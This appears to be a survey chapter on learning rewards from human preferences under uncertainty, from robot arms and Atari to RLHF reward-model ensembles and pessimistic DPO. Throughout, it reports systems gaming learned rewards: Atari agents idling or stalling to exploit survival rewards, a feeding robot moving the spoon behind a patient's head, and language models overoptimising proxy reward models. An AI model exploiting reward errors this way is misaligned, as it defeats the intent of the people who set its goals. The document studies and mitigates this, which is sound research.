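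The robot's belief consists of weighted samples of θ. An answer multiplies each sample's weight by the probability of that answer under that θ, and the resulting fall in total weight is the volume removed. Under the first rule, the program looks for a question that removes a lot of volume whichever answer the person gives. To see the weakness of this rule, suppose there are two equally likely values of θ, and the program can show either two identical trajectories or two different ones.

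| Trajectories shown | P(first preferred), θ₁ | P(first preferred), θ₂ | Least volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Different | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.54 bits |

The first rule selects the identical pair, although the person would answer at random and the robot would learn nothing. Either answer halves the weight of both samples, so the total falls but their relative weights stay the same. Information gain, which Mindermann and colleagues also used to choose their questions, selects the different pair. If the person never makes mistakes, the two rules agree on questions with a clear answer, because removing half the volume then rules out half the possibilities.

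Information gain can still lead to strange questions. Katz and colleagues show one in which the driver must choose between a car that repeatedly crashes into another and a car that leaves the road and drives backwards. They wanted people to judge realistic driving, so their program picks two values of θ that are both probable and far apart, and shows the best trajectory for each. This gives up some information but produces questions that a driver might have an opinion about.

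### A learned feature for each driver

Sadigh and colleagues' questions had produced almost the same reward for every driver. Katz and colleagues suspected that the features were too crude to show how drivers differ. They kept four hand-written features, for staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions, and added a fifth computed by a neural network:

R(s; θ) = θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θ₄φ₄(s) + θ₅φ_NN(s).

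Training adjusts the network and the five weights together so the model gives high probability to the trajectories the person chose. The network's inputs are the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car.

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions chosen for them and another 75 that were the same for everyone. The program trained 40 networks on the first 70 answers, used the next 30 to select the best five, and predicted the last 75. The learned feature improved these predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 per cent. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best.

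In plots of one driver's learned feature, the value is high for driving straight ahead and drops near the other car and off the road. At first, the network could not distinguish being in front of the other car from being behind it, because its only information about that car was the distance to it. Adding an input for relative position and speed revealed that this driver preferred to be in front.

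With the hand-written features alone, the best trajectories for nearly all the drivers were almost identical. With the learned feature added, the trajectories varied, and all of them stayed on the road and avoided a collision except, again, the one for the driver whose training had failed. Some of the variation may be noise, since the network has about 600 parameters and trained on only 70 answers per driver. The better predictions on new questions suggest that much of it is real, but the study did not ask drivers whether they preferred their own trajectory to another driver's.

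### One model for many kinds of feedback

The methods above differ mainly in what the person can do. Jeon and colleagues' framework treats them all as choices from a set of options:

| What the person does | Her options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | All possible trajectories | That trajectory |
| Pushes the arm | All possible pushes | The planned trajectory, bent by that push |
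| Compares two trajectories | The two on offer | That trajectory |
| Gives a command | All the commands she could give | Trajectories that carry it out |
| Uses an off switch | Press it or leave it | Stopping, or continuing as planned |
| Writes a reward | All the rewards she could write | What the robot would do under that reward |

The same Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of her choice in every row, and the robot can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose two values of θ are equally likely at first. If a push is four times as likely under one of them, and a later answer is three times as likely under that same value, the odds become 12 to 1 and the robot's belief in that value rises to 0.92.

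In this framework, doing nothing is also a choice. If the person watches the arm pass over her laptop and doesn't push it, she may not mind. Bajcsy and colleagues' update doesn't change the estimate of her reward in this case, because without a push the corrected and planned trajectories are the same.

Combining evidence in this way requires a good model of how people choose in each row. If the robot assumes too high a β for pushes, a clumsy shove can outweigh several careful answers. People also teach in different ways. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) gives the example of a person who teaches a robot to sort screws by pointing at a short one. She may have picked the longest short screw to show where the boundary is, or picked a short screw at random. The robot keeps a joint belief over θ and her way of teaching.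 In simulations, it made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed everyone teaches the same way.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) argues that other methods for combining several kinds of feedback are awkward for an arm that should learn a new task while somebody is pushing it. They either need prior information about the tasks the person might have in mind, as Jeon and colleagues' method does, or have to run reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory.

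## Neural reward models in Atari games

For the robot arm and the driving simulator, people chose most of the features by hand. That is much harder for a video game, where the state is an image and nobody knows in advance which patterns of pixels matter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hand-written features with a neural network. For Atari games, the network takes the last four frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs a reward. People train it by watching pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and choosing the better one. They don't need to play well, so the method suits behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot.

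### Learning from pairs of clips

Three processes run at the same time:

1. A policy network plays the game, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from this play and shows them to a person, who chooses one, calls a tie or answers that she can't tell.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to make the answers collected so far more probable.

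The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of an answer from the total predicted reward of each clip. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because they make slips even when one clip is far better. The probability of choosing a clip is therefore 0.9 times the Bradley–Terry probability, plus 0.05. Suppose someone presses the wrong key when comparing two clips whose total predicted rewards differ by 10. The log-probability of her answer is about −10 under the original formula and about −3 under the modified one, so a single slip distorts the learned reward much less.

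The main experiments used seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks. Contractors gave about 5,500 answers per game, which took roughly five hours. They followed written instructions about what counted as good play, so the experiments tested whether comparisons can convey a known goal. This also meant that the hidden game score could be used to measure success.

With simulated answers based on the score, 3,300 comparisons were enough to match or nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning in Beam Rider and Pong. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the program improved substantially but never matched it. Answers from real people usually worked as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. Training on people's answers failed in Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it worked better than training on the score, because people rewarded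 any progress towards overtaking, while the score changes only when a car passes another. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time.

The behaviours that Christiano and colleagues taught a program in 2017 were by far the most complex that anyone had taught through human feedback, and people judged less than 1 per cent of the program's experience. They estimated that 5,000 human answers would cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with 25 dollars for the computing.

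### Too many parameters for a belief

The layer sizes of the Atari reward model imply about 65,000 parameters. Each choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information, so 5,500 answers are far too few to determine them all. Computing an exact belief over 65,000 parameters is also infeasible, and even an approximate one is hard to interpret, because the distance between two values of θ no longer shows how different their rewards are.

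The distance between two settings of a neural reward model's parameters may not reflect how much their rewards differ. For example, suppose a network with one hidden unit gives the reward R = b·max(0, a·s), where s is a number describing the state and θ = (a, b). The values (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are about 9 apart but give the same reward in every state. The values (1, 1) and (1, 0) are only 1 apart, but the second gives a reward of zero everywhere. The range of plausible parameters may therefore greatly overstate or understate the uncertainty about the reward.

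Comparing the outputs of several networks avoids this problem. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and used the average of their outputs as the reward. To choose questions, the program generated ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, used each network to predict the person's answers, and showed the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Like information gain, this rule skips pairs for which every network predicts a roughly even chance of either clip being preferred.

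The researchers called choosing questions by the networks' disagreement a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Three similar networks can share a mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Disagreement affected only which questions were asked, because the policy was trained on the networks' average reward. Later work on language models also lowers the reward when reward models disagree.

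The timing of the questions also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the early clips could not correct it once the program played differently. *FLoRA* (2025), which adapts learned rewards to people's preferred styles, notes a related weakness, that a learned reward may fail to train a new agent from scratch, depending on the questions asked.

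### A belief over the last layer

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, found a way to keep a belief over rewards in Atari games. Their method, Bayesian reward extrapolation, lets a network learn the features and then treats the reward as a weighted sum of them:

1. Collect demonstrations and rank them in pairs. The Atari experiments used 12 recordings of a partly trained game-playing program, which make 66 pairs. The researchers ranked them by game score and masked the score on the screen.
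2. Train a network to compress each set of four frames into 64 numbers, φ(s). From these numbers, it must predict the action between two states, the next state, the number of steps separating two states, and which of two demonstrations ranks higher. It must also reconstruct the original frames.
3. Freeze the network. The reward is now θ·φ(s), where θ contains only the 64 weights of the last layer and has length 1.
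4. Add up φ(s) along each demonstration i, and store the total as Φᵢ.
5. Draw samples of θ by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The likelihood is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the 66 rankings, with θ·Φᵢ as the return of demonstration i.
6. To evaluate a policy, run it 100 times, average its feature totals to estimate its feature counts μ(π), and compute θ·μ(π) for every sample of θ.

The likelihood compares two recorded trajectories, so the program never has to find the best behaviour for a proposed θ, which was the slow step in earlier Bayesian methods. Because the features are frozen, the frames pass through the network only once. Scoring the 12 demonstrations under a new θ then takes only 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. If the sampler could change every layer, it would have to run all the frames through the network again for each proposal. Evaluating a policy also takes little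 computation, because the same feature counts can be used for every sampled reward.

A laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes without using its graphics card. Ordinary Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours of training on a powerful graphics card for a single sample, so 100,000 would take over a century. The five minutes do not include pre-training. Neighbouring samples are also very similar, because in most of the games a proposal moved θ by only about 0.04. A random walk with steps of that length needs around 600 steps to travel a distance of 1, so if the belief is broad, 100,000 samples may be equivalent to only a couple of hundred independent ones.

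Rankings can also make up for poor demonstrations. On small grids, Brown and colleagues gave their method ten ranked random trajectories, and its policies lost 0.019 in return on average, compared with 0.020 for ordinary Bayesian IRL given ten optimal demonstrations. When both methods received only optimal demonstrations, ordinary Bayesian IRL did better. Javed and colleagues used Brown and colleagues' method to infer beliefs for the cautious planner they tested on the litter robot and the arm.

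### Scores and lower bounds

Brown and colleagues trained policies for the mean reward and for the most probable reward. They compared these policies with T-REX, an earlier method that fits a single best reward network to the same ranked demonstrations. The table gives average game scores.

| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward | Most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
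| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Every learned reward led to better play than the best demonstration. Averaging over the belief helped most in Enduro, where the single most probable reward did badly. The comparison with T-REX doesn't isolate the benefit of using a belief, because the two methods also trained their features differently.

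The belief about the reward is more useful for judging a finished policy. The policy's value at risk at 95 per cent, computed from the sampled rewards, serves as a lower bound on its true return. Brown and colleagues tested these bounds on policies of known quality and on a policy that never presses a button.

| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
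| Beam Rider, trained on the true score | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the true score | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing keeps the game going for almost 100,000 steps, until the emulator stops it. The mean reward is only about 0.001 per step, but the total is more than the trained policy earns in 3,000 steps. Longer games had also tended to score higher, so rewards for survival fitted the rankings well. The problem showed up in the lower bound because some plausible rewards gave the idle screen a small negative value, which also added up over the long game.

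The Breakout results are less reassuring. The policy with by far the best score had the worst bound, so a planner that relied on the bound would have rejected it in favour of doing nothing. The best demonstration scored only 32, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the rankings did not show whether the higher layers of bricks were worth hitting. In Seaquest, the idle policy had a high mean and a high lower bound although it scored nothing, so the bound did not reveal the exploit.

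A few more rankings corrected these errors. For Breakout, the researchers added one recording of each suspect policy, ranked the good one above the original demonstrations and the idle one below them, and drew new samples. The good policy's bound rose to 289.1, and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. In Seaquest, one extra ranked recording of idle play was enough to correct the error.

The bounds also distinguished real attempts at Beam Rider from pretend play, in which a person moved and fired while trying to miss the enemies. The pretend play received a bound of 2.4, compared with 4.5 for an honest but poor attempt and 5.8 for good play. All these recordings had the same length, so the reward measured more than survival.

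### What frozen features leave out

If two situations produce the same 64 numbers, every sample of θ gives them the same reward, so neither more samples nor a lower bound can show that the difference between them matters. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds hold only if pre-training has produced good features, the sampler has explored the belief well and the rankings are accurate. They left detecting a missing feature to future work.

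In their own tests, the results depended heavily on pre-training. When they left ranking prediction out of pre-training but still used the rankings to infer θ, the Enduro score fell to zero and the Beam Rider score fell below 200. Training the features on rankings alone gave a higher score in Space Invaders than the full set of tasks did. An earlier version that lacked some of the tasks led to a Beam Rider policy that repeatedly pressed left and right to stay between two lines of enemy fire. The belief about θ doesn't include uncertainty about any of these choices, because they were fixed before sampling began.

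A reward model can also rely on a feature that merely accompanied good behaviour in the training data. This is called causal confusion, or reward confusion in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024). Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained single reward networks on 52,326 simulated comparisons for three robot tasks, then trained policies on the learned rewards.

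| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these policies higher than the successful ones, so the rewards were at fault, not the policy training. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because fast movement had been slightly more common in good training examples.

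The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. In nearly all the training data, the spoon was in front of the face. Let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative if it is behind. The rewards −x and −|x| are identical in front of the face, but 5 centimetres behind the mouth the first gives +5 and the second −5.

The frozen features determine whether a belief over the last layer would reveal this problem. If they include both x and |x|, then R = −θ₁x − θ₂|x|, and the training data determine only the sum θ₁ + θ₂. If that sum is 1, the reward 5 centimetres behind the mouth could be +5, −5 or anything between, so rewards would vary across samples and a cautious planner would stay in front. If the features include x but not |x|, every sample that fits the data gives a high reward behind the head, so the belief is wrong but shows little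 uncertainty.

Removing irrelevant inputs made the reaching robot much more successful, but larger networks did not reliably help any of the robots. Noisy answers made the policies worse even when accuracy stayed high. Some models with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than models that had trained on less data and had 98.5 per cent accuracy.

In another test, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the feeding robot and its reward model. Success with the learned reward fell from 97 to 4 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99 per cent of the time without seeing the food, so the reward model needed information that the policy did not.

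### Small average errors and large regret

High accuracy on new comparisons doesn't rule out such failures, because the comparisons test the reward model on the behaviour in the data, and optimisation then changes that behaviour. Suppose a robot's true reward per step is 1 for doing its job and 0 for standing still or spinning. In the training data, one step in a thousand shows spinning. The learned reward is correct for working and standing still but gives spinning 10. Its average error on these data is 10/1,000 = 0.01, and it ranks at least 99.8 per cent of random pairs of steps correctly, because at most 0.2 per cent include any spinning.

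A robot that maximises this reward spins all the time. The model gives spinning a reward of 10 per step, but the true reward is 0, so the robot's regret is 1 per step, the largest possible. If spinning had been ten times rarer in the data, the average error would have been only 0.001, but the regret would still be 1.

A short calculation shows what a guarantee requires. Let J(π) be a policy's true average reward per step and Ĵ(π) its average under the learned reward. Let π\* be the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best for the learned one. Since Ĵ(π̂) is at least as large as Ĵ(π\*),

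J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the model undervalues the best policy plus the amount by which it overvalues the policy it produced. If the model's error is at most ε in every situation, the regret is at most 2ε.

An average error of ε over the training data is a much weaker condition. It gives a guarantee only if the policies visit no situation more than C times as often as it occurs in the data. The regret relative to the best policy within that limit is then at most 2Cε. For the spinning robot, C is 1,000 and the bound is 20, which is useless because the regret can't exceed 1. If training kept C to 2, the bound would be 0.04.

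Broad data can also guarantee low regret. If every situation makes up at least a fraction p of the data, C is at most 1/p for every policy, and the regret is at most 2ε/p. With p = 0.001, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00005, which is 200 times smaller than the error in the example. In an Atari game, most possible screens never appear in the data, so p is zero and the guarantee does not apply.

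Keeping the policy close to the training data is more realistic, but this limit can also fail. Tien and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the data, using another learned network to estimate how far the robot had strayed. The robot learned to exploit the penalty too, and performed even worse.

Christiano and colleagues ask people to judge recent clips, which directly corrects the model when it overvalues something the policy does. Once the robot starts to spin, the clips mostly show spinning, people rank it low, and the model's error on spinning shrinks. The two extra rankings in Breakout reduced the model's error on the idle policy in the same way. New clips help less with something like the pot of gold, which the policy may never try if the model undervalues it.

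## Uncertain reward models for language models

Chat assistants have the same problem as the Atari programs, because nobody can list the features of a good answer. Developers instead train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer is replaced by one that outputs a single number. Its θ can contain billions of weights, far too many to compute an exact probability distribution over their values, so most researchers train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty.

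### Staying close to the starting model

Let x be a prompt, y an answer, r(x, y) its score under the reward model, and π_ref the language model before this stage of training. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − κ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over the answers that π writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. The KL coefficient κ sets the price of moving. The best policy is

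π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/κ),

which is the Boltzmann formula with the starting model's probabilities as a prior.

Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad answer 1 per cent of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above everything else. The trained model gives that answer 1.6 per cent of the time with κ = 10 and 60 per cent of the time with κ = 1. A large κ limits the damage from the error, but it would limit the improvement just as much if the answer really were 5 points better.

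The usual training method is PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that failed in the Minecraft game. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler alternative that leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers from it and returns the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of the returned answers' distribution from the starting model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 8.4 for 12,500 answers.

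### Measuring overoptimisation

Too much optimisation against a learned reward makes a language model's answers worse. Measuring this decline requires the true reward at every stage of training, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

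The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as fitted constants, it followed

d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The first curve peaks at d = a/2b. Optimising twice as far, to d = a/b, quadruples the KL divergence and loses all the gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then checked its predictions up to n = 60,000.

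Larger proxies reached higher peaks. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

At any given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

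They also show that simple noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward doesn't fall as the proxy score rises. A fall requires some other kind of error, such as the proxy still rewarding a feature of good answers when it is taken to an extreme and is no longer good. This matters for groups of reward models because averaging their scores reduces independent noise but leaves any error they all share.

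### Three ways to combine reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task:

- the mean of the scores;
- the minimum;
- the mean minus c times the variance of the scores, where the designer chooses c.

If eight out of ten models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −3, the mean is 1 and the minimum is −3. The variance is 4, so the third rule with c = 0.5 gives −1. A single model that greatly overrates an answer can inflate the mean, but not the minimum as long as at least one other model does not overrate the answer.

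The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. Each ensemble had five members, usually with 44 million parameters each. The members started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, so they differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples. In one condition the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

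With best-of-n sampling and noisy labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75 per cent higher than the average for a single reward model. Without noise, the gain was about 30 per cent. Using the minimum or the variance penalty avoided overoptimisation with or without label noise, but using the mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty (κ = 0.01). A single reward model needed κ = 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. Caution helped because training on the mean moved the language model towards answers on which the members disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance among the members' rewards grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but by only about 20 per cent with a variance penalty of c = 0.1.

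Coste and colleagues found that using more than four or five ensemble members brought little benefit and that most reasonable values of c worked. For each method's main PPO result, they chose the KL coefficient using the final gold score, which developers can't observe in real use. Ensembles also take more memory and computation, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites this as a reason to estimate uncertainty with a single reward model.

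### Errors that every member shares

All the reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much this matters. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed within each size. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, using different seeds, which made 25 per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding helpful conversations, and summarising news articles faithfully.

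The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new examples similar to the training data. The largest ones averaged 71.4 per cent on the Reddit task, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time on the Reddit and conversation tasks. The reward models disagreed more as training moved the language model away from its starting point.

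Reward models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate the same answers. When one model picked the best of several answers, others with the same pretraining scored that answer higher than models with different pretraining did. This gap did not disappear in larger models. Ensembles with varied pretraining therefore worked better than ensembles that varied only the later training, and both worked better than a single model.

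Some errors remained even with varied pretraining. Language models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and the assistants overused formulaic layouts. In each case, all the reward models made similar errors. If every reward model in an ensemble gives a long-winded answer 2 points too many, the mean, the minimum and the mean minus a variance penalty are all 2 points too high. The belief over the last layer of an Atari reward model had the same weakness, because all its samples shared one set of features.

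Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. Training against a worst-case return also did worse than ordinary training in Wang, Liu and Blanchet's test. Coste and colleagues got better results with the minimum, but they used labels produced by a gold model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks.

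Taking the minimum across reward models also requires the models to share a zero point, as worst-case planning did in Lavaland. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change its predictions about which answer people prefer, but it can change which answer has the highest minimum score. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small training penalty on the square of the summed scores for each pair of answers, which pulls all the models towards the same zero point.

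### An adversary that pays to be pessimistic

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three of Coste and colleagues' rules from one formula. They replace the single score r(x, y) with a probability distribution p over the answer's possible rewards. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays κ for each unit of KL divergence between them. The answer's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

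min over Q of { E_Q[r] + κ KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To solve this, let M = E_p[exp(−r/κ)], and let Q\* be the distribution p(r) exp(−r/κ)/M, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out the KL divergence between Q and Q\* gives

KL(Q ‖ Q\*) = KL(Q ‖ p) + E_Q[r]/κ + log M.

Multiplying by κ and rearranging,

E_Q[r] + κ KL(Q ‖ p) = κ KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − κ log M.

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It can't be negative, and it is zero when Q = Q\*. The effective reward is therefore

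−κ log E_p[exp(−r/κ)].

When κ is very large, any change to p costs too much, and the effective reward is the mean. As κ approaches zero, changes become free, and the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest possible reward. If p is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[exp(−r/κ)] = exp(−μ/κ + σ²/2κ²), so the effective reward is exactly

μ − σ²/2κ.

This is the variance penalty with c = 1/2κ.

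The ten models in the earlier example, eight scoring an answer 2 and two scoring it −3, show how the exact formula and the Gaussian form differ:

| κ | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Exact effective reward | Gaussian form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 29% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 97% | −1.42 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | Almost 100% | −2.60 | −7.00 |

At κ = 1 the Gaussian form isn't cautious enough, because it doesn't account for the disagreement being all on the low side. At κ = 0.25 it gives −7, although no model scored the answer below −3 and the exact value can never fall below the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian form as a default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score and the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few models. Even the variance estimate has a typical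 error of 71 per cent with five members. For distributions with heavy tails they suggest CVaR instead.

The adversary chooses a reward model separately for each answer, so it can be more pessimistic than any single model in the ensemble. The planner in Lavaland similarly took the worst sample at every step.

The derivation avoids tuning c only by giving the adversary the same κ as the language model's own KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues say they do this for simplicity and that the two need not be equal. Tying them makes some sense, because a language model that may move further from its starting point needs more protection. But in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs, a penalty of c = 0.1 already kept disagreement low, while the formula gives c = 50 for κ = 0.01. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen c may compensate for badly calibrated variances. Their paper is purely theoretical,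 so it provides no evidence that the formula's value works better.

### A derivation that rewards doubt

Hahami and colleagues also derive a second formula by Bayesian reasoning, and this one has the opposite sign. It imagines that each answer either succeeds or fails, and that an answer with reward r succeeds with probability exp(r/κ), after shifting the rewards so that the highest is 0. The starting model supplies the prior over answers, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each answer given that it succeeded. Averaging over the uncertain reward then leads to an effective reward of

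κ log E_p[exp(r/κ)].

This is never below the mean. In the example, it is 1.78 at κ = 1, while the mean is 1.00 and the pessimistic value is −1.42.

Uncertainty about an answer's reward r raises its effective reward because the probability of success grows exponentially with r. A possible increase in r adds more to the average probability of success than an equally large possible decrease subtracts. An answer of uncertain quality is therefore more likely to be among the successes than an answer with the same mean reward and no uncertainty, just as a list of the year's richest investors contains many who took large risks.

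Both formulas require an assumption beyond uncertainty about the reward. The KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so averaging the original training objective over the belief only replaces r with its mean, as in the grid world. The optimistic formula adds an assumption about how reward leads to success, and the pessimistic one adds an adversary. The argument for the adversary is that training selects for answers the reward models overrate, so the errors on those answers will not average out to zero.

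### Fewer bad runs but no better average

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, use disagreement to adjust the KL penalty and leave the reward as it is. For each answer, their version of PPO maximises

r − σ² log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)],

where σ² is the variance of the answer's score. Doubling an answer's probability costs 0.69 points if the variance is 1 and 2.8 points if it is 4. The language model therefore stays closer to its starting behaviour on answers whose scores are uncertain.

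They trained 80 language models with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO in each of seven settings. They used GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B, all small by current standards. The table shows the share of trained models that scored no better than the starting model. It covers the GPT-2 setting and, of the others, those with the largest and smallest improvements.

| Language model and source of rewards | Ordinary PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
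|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ensemble of ten | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

The share fell in all seven settings, but the average true reward was statistically the same under both methods. Developers who can train only one model would still benefit from the lower risk of a bad result.

The test of exploitation was weak, however. In six of the seven settings, a large language model rated the aesthetic value of each text with a range, such as 30 to 50. The training reward was a random number from that range, and the midpoint was treated as the true reward. The training reward was therefore correct on average and had no systematic error to exploit. Only the GPT-2 setting used a separate reward model as the true reward, and its ten reward models shared everything except their last layer.

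The two methods also differed in the overall strength of the penalty. Ordinary PPO used a coefficient of 1 for every answer. In Banerjee and colleagues' benchmark tests of the ten-member ensemble, the median variance was above 3, so the new method probably penalised most changes more heavily. Some of its greater consistency may come from staying closer to the starting model. Comparing it with ordinary PPO at the same average penalty would show how much the variances themselves contribute.

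### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

r(x, y) = κ log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + κ log Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers sum to 1. Z(x) is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains depends only on the language model, which can learn directly from people's choices.

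Direct alignment algorithms don't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. The curve has half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fits about as well as the curve.

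*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum rule to language models trained in this way. Its method, PEPO, divides the preference data into L parts and trains a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each. An answer's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any of the L adapted models gives it, after a correction that gives the models a common zero point for each prompt.

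Suppose, ignoring the correction, that one member gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The lowest values for each answer are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33. PEPO therefore gives B, on which the members agree, the highest probability, whereas averaging the members would have made C the most likely answer. The program can sample from this distribution by drawing an answer from one member and accepting it with a probability equal to the answer's lowest value divided by the value that member gave it. It rejects more answers when the members disagree, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a model might reply "I do not know" after too many rejections.

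PEPO provably competes with any policy whose usual answers are well represented in the data. DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover the answers of every possible policy, including bad ones. Earlier cautious versions of DPO have guarantees like PEPO's, but using them requires knowing how the answers in the data were generated, which is often impossible when they came from several proprietary models.

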